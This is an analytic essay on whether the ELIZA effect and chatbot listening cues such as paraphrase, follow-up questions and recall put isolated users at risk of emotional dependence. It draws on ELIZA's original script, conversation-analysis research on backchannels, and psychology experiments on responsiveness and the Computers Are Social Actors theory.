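# Listening cues, self-disclosure and emotional dependence in companion chatbots: does the ELIZA effect put isolated users at risk?

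## The question and the terms it depends on

A companion chatbot is a conversational program built or used mainly for friendship, romance or emotional support. These programs give signs of listening, such as acknowledging what the user has typed, paraphrasing it, asking a follow-up question or bringing up something from last week, and many users confide in them. The ELIZA effect is the tendency to attribute understanding, feeling or other human traits to a program because of how it converses. It is named after ELIZA, a program that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) between 1964 and 1966. A common worry is that this tendency puts lonely or isolated people at risk because they feel heard, tell the program more and eventually need it. Whether the worry is justified depends a good deal on what "isolated", "need" and "puts at risk"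 mean.

### How ELIZA made a reply

ELIZA held almost no information about the world. It worked from a script, a list of keywords, each with patterns to look for and ready-made replies with a gap for the user's own words. The script that made it famous, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist in the tradition of Carl Rogers, who encourages clients to keep talking by turning their statements back to them. In *ELIZA*, Weizenbaum (1966) described the procedure in detail and printed the script, so anyone can work out by hand how the program would reply to "I am sad".

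The program reads the sentence from left to right and looks up each word. It replaces "I" with "you" and "am" with "are", which leaves "you are sad". Both words are also keywords of equal rank, so the program uses the first, "I", and tries the patterns under it in order. The first pattern requires "you want" or "you need", so it doesn't match. The second requires "you are" followed somewhere by sad, unhappy, depressed or sick, and matches. The program inserts "sad" into the first reply on the list and types "I am sorry to hear you are sad". It also records that it has used this reply. When another sentence matches the same pattern, it moves on to the second reply, which is a question: "Do you think coming here will help you not to be sad".

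The conversation that Weizenbaum published shows both steps. The user types that her boyfriend says she is depressed, and the program replies with the condolence. She types that it's true, she is unhappy, and the program replies with the question. Between the two replies the program only advanced a counter from one to two, but a reader easily sees a therapist moving from sympathy to inquiry.

The four words in that pattern do not include "lonely", and the script has no separate entry for it. A user who typed "I am lonely" would match a more general pattern and receive "Is it because you are lonely that you came to me", which sounds, if anything, more perceptive than the condolence.

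When a sentence contained no keyword, ELIZA usually typed a reply that fits almost any conversation, such as "Please go on". Occasionally it returned to something the user had said earlier. Whenever "my" was the most important keyword in a sentence, Weizenbaum's program stored a reworked copy of that sentence. *Joseph Weizenbaum's Original ELIZA* (Shrager, 2021), by the computer scientist who found the lost source code in MIT's archives, describes a counter that runs repeatedly from one to four. If the counter is at four when a sentence without a keyword arrives, the program types the oldest stored item. This is how ELIZA comes back to the user's boyfriend at the end of the published conversation.

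A listening cue is any signal that suggests to people that someone is listening, whether or not anyone has understood anything. ELIZA, a program from 1966, already produced the main listening cues of a modern companion chatbot: acknowledgement, paraphrase, follow-up questions and recall. Weizenbaum chose psychiatry because a psychiatrist may act as if he knew nothing. If a patient mentions a boat ride and the psychiatrist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the psychiatrist has a purpose in asking. By making this assumption, Weizenbaum wrote, the patient keeps up a "sense of being heard and understood".

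### The secretary who wanted privacy

The most famous evidence for the ELIZA effect is an anecdote that Weizenbaum (1967) told briefly in *Contextual Understanding by Computers*. His secretary, who had watched him work on the program for a long time, asked to try it. She knew it was a machine, but after typing a few sentences she asked him to leave the room. At the time, he presented the story as a sign of how well the program maintained an illusion of understanding.

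Weizenbaum's tone was darker by 1976, when he published *Computer Power and Human Reason*. Holohan and Müller (2024), in *Beyond humanism*, quote a passage from the book in which he recalls how quickly and deeply people became emotionally involved with the computer. When he suggested recording everyone's conversations overnight, people accused him of spying on their most intimate thoughts. He concluded that very short exposures to a fairly simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

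This is Weizenbaum's own recollection, and he used it to support an argument. There was no comparison group, and no one counted the people who tried the program and were unmoved. In his 1967 account, the idea was the secretary's, but in a recording broadcast by the podcast 99% Invisible, he says that he asked her into his office and sat her down at the keyboard. Berry and Ciston (2024) searched MIT's records for her and wondered whether she might be a composite of several users or even a running joke. They later added that they were fairly certain of her name, which suggests that she existed but doesn't confirm his account of the scene.

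The published conversation has a similar problem. Berry and Ciston compare it with a March 1965 version in which the user hopes to get along with her father, rather than her mother as in the published one. Shrager thinks Weizenbaum almost certainly constructed the exchange, or at least heavily edited a real one, and knows of no genuine transcripts from the original program except those from a psychiatric experiment published in 1967. *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025) reports that the recovered code, run with the 1966 script, followed the printed dialogue in all but two places. ELIZA could therefore do what Weizenbaum reported, but it is much less clear what real users typed to it or what they felt.

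Even if the story happened just as Weizenbaum told it, the secretary may not have been deluded. Holohan and Müller doubt that the inventor's friends and colleagues really believed there was a human at the other end of the line. She may have wanted privacy, as people do with a diary, because she was perhaps about to type something personal and Weizenbaum, by his own account, was looking over her shoulder. Those who protested against the overnight recordings need not have believed the machine had a mind either, since Weizenbaum would have read the recordings. He had also told first-time users of DOCTOR to imagine a problem, pretend that they were talking to a psychiatrist and on no account drop the role, so some of the confiding was people following his instructions.

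Weizenbaum wrote in 1966 that some subjects were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human, which suggests they mistook the program for a person. He didn't say how many there were.

Believing that a program understands is different from responding to it as one would to a listener while knowing that it isn't one. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, whose 1995 description Berry and Ciston quote, meant the first. He described people reading more understanding than is warranted into words that a computer has strung together. Researchers usually measure the ELIZA effect with questionnaires on anthropomorphism, the attribution of human traits to something that isn't human, and these also tend to measure belief. The secretary's case, if it illustrates either, illustrates the second. A user like her could score low on such a questionnaire and still become attached.

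In his 1966 paper, Weizenbaum suggested experiments that would make ELIZA worse step by step to see when people stop finding it credible. Shrager (2024), in *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, argues that Weizenbaum built the program as a platform for studying how people interpret and misinterpret a machine in conversation. People lost sight of that purpose because ELIZA became famous as a talking psychiatrist.

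### Companion chatbots now

Today's companions run on large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text to compose a reply to whatever the user writes, so they don't need a rule for "sad". Holohan and Müller list Replika, Kindroid, Nomi and Character.AI among them. Replika's makers have advertised a companion "who cares", and Kindroid's makers a friend with "lifelike memory". Products such as Woebot and Wysa are marketed as help with mental health instead. Holohan and Müller find the border between the two kinds blurry and largely a matter of marketing and regulation, because a company can launch a companion without the regulatory approval that a treatment needs. Most of these products are openly artificial, so the typical user, like the secretary, knows they are talking to a program.

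Companion chatbots are widely used, at least among young people. A 2025 study found that 72 percent of teenagers had talked to an AI companion at least once and that more than half did so regularly, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World's First Chatbot Dedicated His Life*. Across all ages, Holohan and Müller put the number of registered users of companion and therapy chatbots in the millions. Neither figure is a good measure of risk, because the 72 percent includes teenagers who were just curious, registered accounts may go unused for years, and teenagers as a group are not especially short of people to talk to.

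### Lonely, isolated, or wanting company

Loneliness is the painful feeling that one's relationships fall short of what one wants. The standard questionnaire is the UCLA Loneliness Scale, and a typical question from its short form is "How often do you feel that you lack companionship?" Social isolation is having few contacts or confidants, whether or not one minds. The Lubben Social Network Scale measures it by counting relatives and friends, with questions such as "How many relatives do you see or hear from at least once a month?" People often have one without the other. A widower who speaks to one neighbour a week may be content with that, and a student may feel lonely in a crowded hall of residence.

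The desire to connect means wanting company, support or someone to talk to now, which is different from being lonely. Some people who have been lonely for years stop looking for company, while someone with plenty of friends may badly want to talk at two in the morning. The nearest well-known questionnaire is the Need to Belong Scale, in which people rate statements such as "I do not like being alone", but it measures a lasting trait. Measuring the momentary desire would require an item about the present, such as "Right now I would like to talk to someone" (an invented example). If chatbots appeal mainly to this momentary desire, a general loneliness score will be a poor guide to who is drawn to them.

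The loneliness question also doesn't distinguish between seeing more people and starting to count a chatbot as a companion. Someone who has talked to a chatbot every evening for a month may report less lack of companionship for either reason. The Lubben count mostly avoids this problem because it covers only relatives and friends, though a respondent who considers the chatbot a friend might still include it.

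### Dependent, or just a heavy user

Emotional dependence means feeling that one needs the chatbot and being distressed when it is unavailable. To illustrate, a dependent user might agree with the statement "I would feel lost if I could no longer talk to my chatbot." Problematic use involves loss of control over one's use and damage to the rest of one's life. On the Bergen Social Media Addiction Scale, which measures a similar problem with a different technology, respondents report, among other things, how often they have tried to cut down without success. Frequent use is a quantity, such as minutes a day or messages a week, which researchers can read from the program's records without asking users.

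Each can occur without the others. Someone may chat for two hours a day and barely notice an outage. Someone else may need ten minutes before bed and lie awake without them. A third may play out stories with a chatbot until four in the morning and miss work, without being particularly attached to it. Frequent use may even be part of how a chatbot helps, as weekly appointments are part of a patient's treatment.

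The questionnaires separate problematic use from dependence less clearly than the definitions do. The Bergen scale, for instance, also has an item on becoming restless or troubled when one cannot use social media, and such distress is half of the definition of dependence. If researchers adapt such a scale to chatbots and find that "problematic" users are also "dependent", that is partly because they have measured the same distress twice.

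### The supposed chain

The worry is about a chain of events. A listening cue makes the user feel heard, or leads the user to attribute a mind to the chatbot. That encourages self-disclosure, which means telling another party personal information; researchers measure its amount, intimacy or emotional content. The user then comes back, and after enough visits depends on the chatbot. This is plausible, but any step could fail to happen, and at most steps something good could happen instead.

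A listening cue may make a user feel heard, which is part of what psychologists call perceived responsiveness, the feeling that a partner understands, values and cares for you. A user might feel this way about a program while being certain that it has no mind, or might believe it has a mind and still find it a poor listener. Isolation could strengthen the link between the cue and the user's impression if people who lack company more readily see a machine as company, as some theories of anthropomorphism predict.

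Some users may confide in a chatbot because they do *not* attribute a mind to it, in which case a stronger ELIZA effect would make them more guarded. Pamela McCorduck, a historian of artificial intelligence, told 99% Invisible that people feel free to open up to what they take to be a machine that doesn't judge. Isolated people have another reason to confide in a chatbot, which is that they have nobody else to tell. Disclosure is also the first step at which users could benefit, since putting a trouble into words may bring relief whether or not anyone is listening. The psychiatrist Kenneth Colby saw ELIZA as a possible treatment, having worked at a state hospital where patients saw a therapist perhaps once a month.

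The next link is the user's return to the chatbot. A chatbot that recalls last week's conversation spares its user from explaining everything to someone new. An isolated person may have no close friend to confide in instead, so isolation could strengthen this link too. But people also return to things that do them good, so a record of visits can't show whether a user is dependent on the chatbot or benefiting from it.

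Harm and benefit are hardest to tell apart early on in the last step, from repeated use to dependence. Spending an hour a day with a chatbot may give one person the confidence to phone her sister but lead another to stop phoning his. Isolated users who lose access could lose their only confidant, but they also have fewer contacts for the chatbot to crowd out. Dependence could also arise without any ELIZA effect, simply because the chatbot is available in the middle of the night when nobody else is.

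It is hard to judge whether disclosure and reliance grow faster than any benefit, because the three have no common unit. Researchers count disclosures or rate their intimacy, and they measure dependence and loneliness with separate questionnaires. If they have measured everything more than once, they can divide each change by the standard deviation (the usual spread of scores between people) and compare the results. Even then, equal changes on this scale may not matter equally to the person.

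### What "predicts" would mean

Most of the disagreement about this evidence is about what "predicts" means. The following example, in which all the numbers are invented, shows the word's different senses. Two hundred people, half of them socially isolated, use a companion chatbot for two months. They rate how far they feel heard by it on a scale from 1 to 7, and their emotional dependence on it from 1 to 5.

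Suppose the researchers survey every participant once and find that users who feel more heard are also more dependent, with a correlation of 0.3. A correlation ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means the two scores show no tendency to rise or fall together. The correlation doesn't show what caused what. The same 0.3 could arise if feeling heard made users dependent, if dependent users thought better of the chatbot and so reported feeling more heard, or if something else, such as a painful divorce, increased both.

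To show that feeling heard predicts later dependence, researchers also need to find that, among people who began equally dependent, those who felt more heard in week one end up more dependent in week eight. That result would rule out the possibility that dependence in week eight produced the feeling in week one, but not the possibility that an earlier event, such as a divorce, led to both.

The surest way to test causation is to assign people to groups at random. The researchers give 100 people a chatbot that paraphrases and asks follow-up questions and another 100 the same chatbot without those cues, with 50 isolated people in each group. Divorces are then about equally common in both groups. If dependence ends up half a point higher in the group with the cues, then the cues raised it, unless the difference is due to chance.

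Mediation is a claim about how they raised it. Say the cues increase feeling heard by 1 point; call this path *a*. And say that within each group, every extra point of feeling heard goes with 0.3 points more dependence; call this path *b*. The indirect effect, the part that passes through feeling heard, is the product of the two:

*a* × *b* = 1 × 0.3 = 0.3

The cues raised dependence by 0.5 in total, so the remaining 0.2 came through some other route. The same calculation works with a score for attributing a mind in place of feeling heard. The weak point is *b*, because the experiment randomized who got the cues but not who felt heard. *b* is therefore still a correlation, which a confounder such as divorce could explain. In a single survey, where nobody assigned anything, *a* is also only a correlation. The product of *a* and *b* can then be large and statistically convincing even though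 the proposed causal chain is wrong.

Moderation means that the strength of the link between two variables depends on a third variable. Suppose the cues raise feeling heard by 1.5 points among isolated users and by only 0.5 among other users. If *b* is 0.3 for everyone, the indirect effect is 0.45 for isolated users and 0.15 for the others, and isolation moderates the link between the cues and feeling heard. But researchers can't randomly assign people to be isolated, so the difference might be due to age, illness or anything else that tends to accompany isolation.

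This is easy to confuse with a much simpler finding. Suppose the isolated users are also a full point more dependent than the others whichever chatbot they get. A survey would pick up that extra point, and a journalist might well blame it on the chatbot's listening manner, even though the cues did not cause it. Anyone who claims that the ELIZA effect is a special danger to isolated people has to show something like the gap between 0.45 and 0.15.

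## How listening cues work between people

Users bring habits they learned with people to their conversations with chatbots. Conversation analysts, who study recordings of ordinary talk, have worked out what many listening cues do, and psychologists have tested what happens when a listener stops giving the cues or fakes them. Their findings are relevant to the early steps in the supposed chain, from listening cues to self-disclosure.

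### What "mm hm" does

The smallest of these cues is the backchannel, a short signal such as "yes" or "uh-huh" that a listener gives while the other person keeps the turn. The term comes from the linguist Victor Yngve, who in 1970 used "back channel" for the route these messages take; researchers now use it for the messages themselves. *Listeners as Co-Narrators* (Bavelas, Coates and Johnson, 2000) quotes his argument that both people in a conversation send and receive at the same time. Theorists had usually described one person sending and the other receiving, with the roles switching at each turn.

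Emanuel Schegloff (1982), in *Discourse as an Interactional Achievement*, explained backchannels such as "uh huh" by the way people take turns in conversation. Whenever a speaker reaches a point where a sentence could be complete, someone else may start talking. A listener who says only "uh huh" at that point passes up the chance, and the speaker goes on. Schegloff called such signals continuers. He thought the more obvious explanation, that backchannels are signs of attention, explained too little. Almost any reply shows some attention to what came before it, and so does looking at the speaker, so attention doesn't explain why people say "uh huh" in particular, or why they say it where they do.

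One of his examples is a call to a radio talk show. A woman tells the host "Let me ask you this" and starts to describe waiting for a cab. She checks that someone she heard him talking to earlier was a cab driver, and he says "yup". This is clearly not the question she announced, so he keeps waiting for it. She says that she is standing on a corner, that she lives in Queens and that it's near Queens Boulevard, and he says "mm hm" after each detail. When a cab comes along in the story, she acts out waving her arm and calling to it, and he says "mm hm" again. She then leaves the story to tell him that she is waving her arm right now, in her living room, and she laughs. This time he laughs too. She goes back to the story, telling him that the cab drove straight past her and that there is a cab stand a few blocks further on, and he returns to "mm hm". When she finally asks whether the driver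 wasn't supposed to stop for her, he takes a full turn, beginning "If he is on duty".

Between the street corner and the question, the host says "mm hm" eight times and "right" twice, and laughs once. Most of the "mm hm"s let the caller continue, but the one after the arm-waving comes where she seems to have wanted a laugh. Schegloff suggests that the host may have been withholding it, and that this is why she abandoned the story to describe her living room. If he is right, a listener can change what someone tells them by withholding a reaction.

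Schegloff also distinguishes claiming to understand from showing it. A listener who says "uh huh" shows only that he thinks the story is unfinished, and he can be wrong. Another caller told the host about a judge who had voided a contract with unfair small print. The host said "mm hm" after what the caller had meant as the ending, and the caller had to explain his point. A listener who says "uh huh" only claims to understand the content of the story. Speakers have a sensible reason to believe him, because he could have said "huh?" or "who?" instead, and someone who doesn't ask seems to have had no trouble following, but a listener who isn't following at all will also let the chance to ask pass.

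### Taking the teller's side

A listener can help a story along without sympathizing with the person telling it. In *Stance, Alignment, and Affiliation During Storytelling*, Stivers (2008) calls this kind of help alignment, which means treating the story as under way and letting the teller continue. Affiliation means endorsing the teller's attitude to the events, whether the teller presents them as funny, sad or outrageous. Stivers studied about 40 videotaped stories told in American English and argued that listeners who say "mm hm" are only aligning, while those who nod in the middle of a story are also affiliating.

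In one recording, a woman tells a dinner guest about the time she and her housemate looked after a dog. She first says that the dog's owners came to dinner, which doesn't show how she felt, and the guest says "mm hm". When she then acts out how eagerly she and her housemate offered to keep the dog, the guest nods. In another recording, a hair stylist tells a colleague that she has a gift certificate for the place where she plans to celebrate her boyfriend's birthday, and the colleague says "mm hm". The stylist adds that the certificate was for her own birthday, which hardly matters to the story, and looks up. The stylist moves on only after her colleague nods.

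A nod alone is not enough at the end of a story. One listener, told that a separating couple had spent a great last night together, nodded and immediately added "That's awesome." A young man described riding skateboards down steep hills in climbing helmets, and when his listener only nodded, he complained that the listener didn't give a damn. Endorsing the teller's view too early can also go wrong. One woman was still describing the plot of a play when her friend said how good it sounded, and she told the friend to wait.

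This is a close reading of 40 nods, and only two came where a story might have been over. The claim about endings therefore rests mainly on how rare such nods were and how people repaired them. Affiliation also commits a listener to less than it may seem. In Stivers's example, a patient explains to her doctor why she fears that a lump is cancer. If the doctor nods, she thinks he accepts how she came to be worried, but she doesn't take the nod as a diagnosis.

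### What a distracted listener does to a story

Recordings like these can't show how a person would have told the same story to a worse listener. Bavelas and colleagues tried to find out by experiment. They divided listeners' responses into generic ones, such as a nod or "mhm", which fit almost any story, and specific ones, which fit only what the teller has just said. One listener, for example, looked concerned when the teller described a truck flipping over an embankment. Goodwin's *Between and Within* (1986) had already made a similar distinction between continuers and "assessments" such as "wow", which treat what someone has just said as remarkable.

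The participants were pairs of students who didn't know each other. One told the other about a close call, an accident or near miss that had turned out all right. The first experiment had 39 pairs. Most of the listeners either just listened or prepared to summarize or retell the story, but ten had to count the days left until Christmas while the other person talked. During the first minute, the listeners who followed the story gave about 13 generic responses and 4 specific ones, while those who were counting days gave about 6 generic and 0.3 specific.

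The counters may have withdrawn from the conversation, and the tellers, who knew about the task, may not have bothered to tell the story properly. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment with 24 pairs, in which half the listeners pressed a hidden button whenever they heard a word beginning with *t*. These listeners looked constantly at the teller and listened closely for letters rather than meaning, and the tellers didn't know what the task was. Generic responses fell only to about 80 percent of their normal rate, while specific responses fell from 2.2 a minute to 0.08, or about one every twelve minutes.

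In both experiments, people told their stories less well to distracted listeners. In the first, raters who could see only the teller gave stories told to listeners who were counting days an average of 2.15 out of 5, against 3.10 for the other stories, although other raters found the plots equally promising. In the second, the researchers scored each ending for faults such as rambling, choppy delivery or needless insistence that the danger had been real. Endings averaged 2.25 faults out of a possible 3 with a distracted listener and 0.40 with a normal one. One skilful storyteller described a falling tree that clipped his foot as he ran. He got a slight nod and a smile, then went on for several more sentences, explaining the danger again and wondering aloud how exciting the story was.

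The distraction reduced both specific and generic responses, and the difference between the two reductions wasn't statistically significant in either experiment, so the experiments don't show that the loss of specific responses in particular spoiled the stories. Tran, Cha and Jeong (2025), whose listening robot appears below, cite them as if they had compared specific responses with generic ones. Bavelas and colleagues also explain that they couldn't run a mediation analysis, the calculation of *a* × *b* in the previous section, because a dull story draws fewer responses and fewer responses make the story duller. The same difficulty affects *The Distracted Ear*, a later study of 30 pairs, which found that with normal listeners more frequent specific feedback went with better narration.

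There is better evidence that listeners affect the direction a story takes. Tolins and Fox Tree (2014), in *Addressee backchannels steer narrative development*, used recorded dialogues and a test in which people completed narratives. Storytellers tended to move on to a new event after a generic response, but after a specific one they tended to say more about the event they had just mentioned. If the event is painful, saying more about it may well mean confiding more, though the study didn't measure intimacy. Bavelas and colleagues mention a 1997 study by Deborah Tatar that came closer to self-disclosure, in which people talked about something that had made them proud or ashamed. They told shorter stories and felt less engaged when the listener was busy counting words.

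### From a response to closeness

A well-timed "oh no" may improve a story. In 1988, the psychologists Harry Reis and Phillip Shaver proposed the intimacy process model, which offers an explanation of how it could also bring two people closer. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* (Smith, Bradbury and Karney, 2025) uses this model to assess companion chatbots.

Suppose Anna discloses to a colleague, Ben, that she is afraid of losing her job. Ben responds, perhaps by asking what has happened. Anna interprets his response in light of what she expects from him, so if she considers him a gossip, the question may feel like prying. If she perceives him as responsive, she feels closer to him. She may then tell him more, and he may confide something in return, which starts the process again with the roles reversed.

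In the model, whether Anna feels closer to Ben depends on how she perceives his response. He may care a great deal but express it so clumsily that she feels no closer, or he may make her feel closer by happening to ask the right question when he isn't paying attention.

Jean-Philippe Laurenceau, Lisa Feldman Barrett and Paula Pietromonaco tested the model with diaries in 1998. Participants filled in a form after each social interaction, for one week in one study and two weeks in another. They rated how much they had disclosed, how much the other person had disclosed, how responsive that person had seemed and how intimate the interaction had felt. Interactions with more disclosure felt more intimate, whichever person disclosed, and perceived responsiveness accounted for part of the link. In the two-week study, disclosing emotions was more strongly linked to intimacy than disclosing facts.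 Because participants wrote their entries soon after each interaction, they had little time to forget or reinterpret what had happened. But each participant gave all four ratings at once, so a conversation that went well for some other reason could have raised them all.

In the model, the step to feeling close requires only perceived responsiveness, which would explain how someone could feel close to a chatbot that understands nothing. The partner's disclosure is harder for a chatbot to supply because it has no life experiences to disclose, though it can invent them. Smith and colleagues consider the lack of mutuality the greatest difference between relationships with chatbots and human ones, because a chatbot can affect its user in many ways but has no real needs for the user to attend to. The model's outcome is closeness, which is usually welcome between people. It does not imply that someone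 who feels close to a partner will be distressed whenever the partner is away.

### Whether speakers can tell

People are bad at noticing when a listener isn't paying attention. Across five studies with 1,225 participants, Collins, Minson and colleagues (2023) found that people's minds wandered from the conversation 24 percent of the time (*Conveying and Detecting Listening During Live Conversation*). Faber, Rees and D'Mello found a similar figure, about 19 percent, among 144 people negotiating in pairs by computer (*Mind wandering during conversations affects subjective but not objective outcomes*).

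UCLA Anderson Review's *The Listening Gap* describes each of the five studies. In one, 200 people talked in pairs over Zoom for 25 minutes and reported privately every five minutes whether they were listening and whether they thought their partner was. Speakers were right about their partner 70 percent of the time. If minds wandered 24 percent of the time in these conversations, speakers would have been right more often, 76 percent of the time, by always assuming that their partner was listening. When listeners admitted that their minds had wandered, nearly 80 percent of their partners thought they were paying attention.

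In another study, pairs talked face to face for five minutes while commercials played on a screen behind one of them. Researchers told the person facing the screen to listen, to watch the commercials, or to watch them while pretending to listen. On average, the partners rated all three groups between 5.2 and 5.4 out of 6 for attentiveness. People told only to watch the commercials got the lowest ratings, so there may be a slight difference, but it's too small to help a speaker much. About 300 outsiders who watched one-minute clips from the experiments did no better, even with tips on what to look for. They identified the listener's instructions 37 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected from guessing.

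In the study closest to a chatbot user's situation, researchers told all listeners in ten-minute Zoom calls to come across as excellent listeners, but garbled a quarter, half or three quarters of what some of them heard. Speakers rated their partner's engagement at 6.22 out of 7 when the partner could hear everything, and at 6.00 when three quarters was garbled. Speakers' ratings of how far they felt heard, validated and cared about dropped only when three quarters was garbled, and held up when their partner missed half of what they said.

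So people can feel heard by another person who doesn't understand them, and the illusion ELIZA's users experienced can also occur between people. The listeners in these studies had human faces and voices, though, which may explain much of the effect.

These results are somewhat at odds with those of Bavelas and colleagues, who found that people told their stories much less well to distracted listeners. The tasks differed, as counting every *t* probably leaves less attention to spare than a commercial does, and some of the later listeners were trying to look attentive. Bavelas's team also measured how well people told their stories, while the later team measured how attentive people thought their partners were, and a storyteller may falter without knowing why.

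### Why a cue that is easy to fake is still useful

Collins (2022) notes in *When listening is spoken* that listeners have to show their attention through behaviour, which makes deception possible. In 1988, the linguist Wolfram Bublitz called habitual backchannels "perfect devices for pretending to listen", according to the UCLA Anderson Review.

This is partly because a continuer works even when it is insincere. The radio host's "mm hm" let the caller go on with her story whether or not he cared about cabs. Believing the cue is also usually harmless, because if people's minds wander a fifth or a quarter of the time, they are listening the rest of the time.

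People who know each other can also check later whether the other was listening. A friend who nods at the news of your diagnosis but asks the next week how your holiday was shows that he wasn't listening, and most people would rather avoid that. Some cues are also harder to fake. The students who were counting *t*s kept saying "mhm" but gave almost no specific responses, because those require following the story. The UCLA Anderson Review reports that Collins therefore advises listeners to supplement their nods by paraphrasing what the speaker said, referring to something they mentioned earlier, and asking follow-up questions.

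Chatbots are best at producing these cues. A good paraphrase from a person takes attention that could have gone elsewhere, so it is evidence that the listener understood and thought the effort worthwhile. A language model's paraphrase is also some evidence that the program has processed the message, and much better evidence than ELIZA's, which came from swapping "I" for "you". But producing it takes no attention away from anything else, and the program would do the same for anyone. The paraphrase is therefore evidence of understanding, at least in a thin sense, but only weak evidence of being valued or cared for, the other two parts of perceived responsiveness. A user who infers all three is applying a rule that works fairly well with people.

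### The same cues from a chatbot

Collins divides listening cues into non-verbal cues such as nods, paralinguistic cues such as "mm hm", and verbal cues. Timing also matters for chatbots, because a program that waits for the user to press "send" can't respond in the middle of the user's turn.

| Cue | What it does between people | Text chatbot | Voice system that can speak during the user's turn |
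|---|---|---|---|
| Continuer ("mm hm") | Passes up a turn so that the speaker goes on | No; "please go on" as a full reply comes closest | Yes, even without processing the words |
| Specific backchannel ("oh no") | Reacts to this moment in the story, often on the teller's side | No | Yes, if it can analyse the words in time |
| Nod, gaze or wince | Shows attention, or sympathy in the middle of a story | No | Only with a body or an animated face |
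| Acknowledgement after the turn ("that sounds hard") | Accepts what the speaker said and may take a side | Yes | Yes |
| Paraphrase | Lets the speaker check what the listener took in | Yes | Yes |
| Follow-up question | Asks for more about something the speaker raised | Yes | Yes |
| Recall | Shows that the listener kept something from earlier | Yes, if the program stores it | Yes, if the program stores it |

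*Backchannels in the lab and in the wild* (2024) compared video, audio and text conversations and found that the medium affected how people used backchannels. In text, a chatbot has to show that it is listening through acknowledgements, paraphrases, follow-up questions and recall of what the user has said. These cues can still be generic, such as "I hear you", or specific to the user's message, such as "after all that revision, failing must have hurt".

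On Stivers's account, people expect a listener to take the teller's side when a story ends, and find a mere nod inadequate. Because a message often ends where a story could be over, a text chatbot that follows human custom will tend to side with its user in reply after reply. It has no equivalent of the nod with which a listener can show sympathy while postponing judgment. If someone sends a long story in several short messages, the chatbot may respond to each one as though the story had ended.

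Recall depends on the product more than any other cue does. Smith and colleagues cite an analysis of about 3,000 comments on Replika's Reddit forum, in which users complained of having to remind their companions of basic facts, such as the users' names and interests. Because a human friend who forgot your name would seem not to care, a chatbot that remembers it may seem caring, although the program has only stored it. Smith and colleagues expected technical limits like forgetting to disappear soon.

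Voice systems can produce true backchannels without understanding the speaker. For *Alexa as an Active Listener*, Cho, Motalebi and colleagues (2022) built a program for Amazon's smart speaker that produced randomly chosen backchannels at preset intervals while people talked about their lives. To protect privacy, it didn't analyse what they said. These backchannels were pure continuers, and by Schegloff's reasoning they could still let people go on talking.

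A more recent system responds to content. Tran, Cha and Jeong (2025), in *A Robot That Listens*, connected a robot with an expressive face to GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI. The system tracks the pitch and loudness of the user's voice to find openings, such as a 0.8-second pause after at least 1.5 seconds of speech, and leaves at least three seconds between backchannels. Attentive listeners in the first experiment by Bavelas and colleagues responded at a similar pace, about every 3.5 seconds. The language model classifies what the user has said as positive, neutral or negative, and the robot says something like "oh wow", "uh-huh" or "oh no" with a matching expression. When the user has finished, the robot adds a short reply that paraphrases the message and reflects the feelings in it.

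The robot's "oh no" falls between a generic and a specific response. It wouldn't suit good news, but the robot would say it after either a failed algebra exam or a death in the family, because its classifier puts both in the same category. A human listener might also say "oh no" to both, but probably in different tones of voice.

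## Why people credit a machine with listening, and whether loneliness makes it likelier

People who hear "oh no" from a robot usually know that a program chose the words. Psychologists have three explanations for why the words may affect them anyway. People may react to social signals by reflex, even when a machine produces them. They may see a mind in the machine because they want company. Or they may confide in the machine because they see no mind in it. Only the second explanation implies that isolated people are especially prone to an illusion.

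### Politeness towards a computer

In the 1990s, Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves of Stanford University argued that people apply social rules to computers without believing that computers are human, a theory known as Computers Are Social Actors. They reasoned that for almost all of human history only living creatures, mostly other people, behaved in a richly social way, so the brain evolved quick, automatic reactions to such behaviour and has had no time to develop an exception for machines. Nass and his colleague Youngme Moon called these reactions mindless, because people follow a social habit without asking whether it makes sense. Reeves and Nass distinguished them from anthropomorphism, which they thought was a conscious belief that takes effort and lapses when people are tired.

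*The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) describes the theory's founding experiment, published in 1994, which tested whether people are polite to a computer. People tend to judge an interviewer's performance more kindly when the interviewer asks about it than when someone else does. Nass's team had a computer teach students 20 facts about American culture and then test them. It told every student that they had got 8 of the 12 questions right, and it praised its own teaching. The students then rated it on adjectives such as "competent" and "friendly", either on the same computer or on an identical one in the next room. The ten students who stayed at the same computer gave it an average of 5.6, and the ten who moved gave it 4.5. The program called itself "this computer", never "I", and used no language that suggested feelings.

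*Talking body* reviews other experiments in this tradition, which found that people rated a computer more highly when researchers called it a teammate and that they preferred computers that flattered them.

Reeves and Nass wrote that all people respond socially to machines, whatever their age or knowledge. If they are right, loneliness should matter little, and Weizenbaum's secretary would be an ordinary case. An isolated widow and a man with a dozen friends should both warm to a chatbot that paraphrases what they say, even if they know it's a program.

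Heyselaar repeated the 1994 experiment at Radboud University with 132 participants, following the original scripts. Both groups gave the computer a score of 5.7. The original difference between the groups was about one and a half standard deviations, judging by the published test statistic, and a study of this size would almost certainly have detected anything close to that.

Heyselaar proposes that the effect occurs only with new technology. The students of 1994 used computers for email and word processing and had probably never used one that behaved socially. Later researchers found social responses to a talking navigation system in 2005 and a lost robot in 2016, but not to a text chatbot in 2003 or to robots in 2021. The 2003 result fits this explanation less well, since most people then had probably never talked to a chatbot.

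Heyselaar also acknowledges that participants may have assumed the two computers were connected, and so been polite to both. The scores fit that idea rather well, because both are close to the 5.6 of the polite students in 1994 and well above the 4.5. But the two sets of scores come from different countries, almost thirty years apart. With only ten students in a group, the 1994 difference may also have been partly due to chance.

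The replication also can't show how people treat a chatbot that says "I" and asks about their mother. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* (2026) argues that the theory should still hold for language models, because they are an emerging technology and give richer social cues than a desktop computer. The argument about cues is convincing, but language models are new to fewer users every year. If the reflex depends on novelty, it should be strongest in the first few days and weak by the time anyone could become dependent. Heyselaar cites a study in which people talked to a chatbot over three weeks and rated it lower for intimacy and likability with each conversation.

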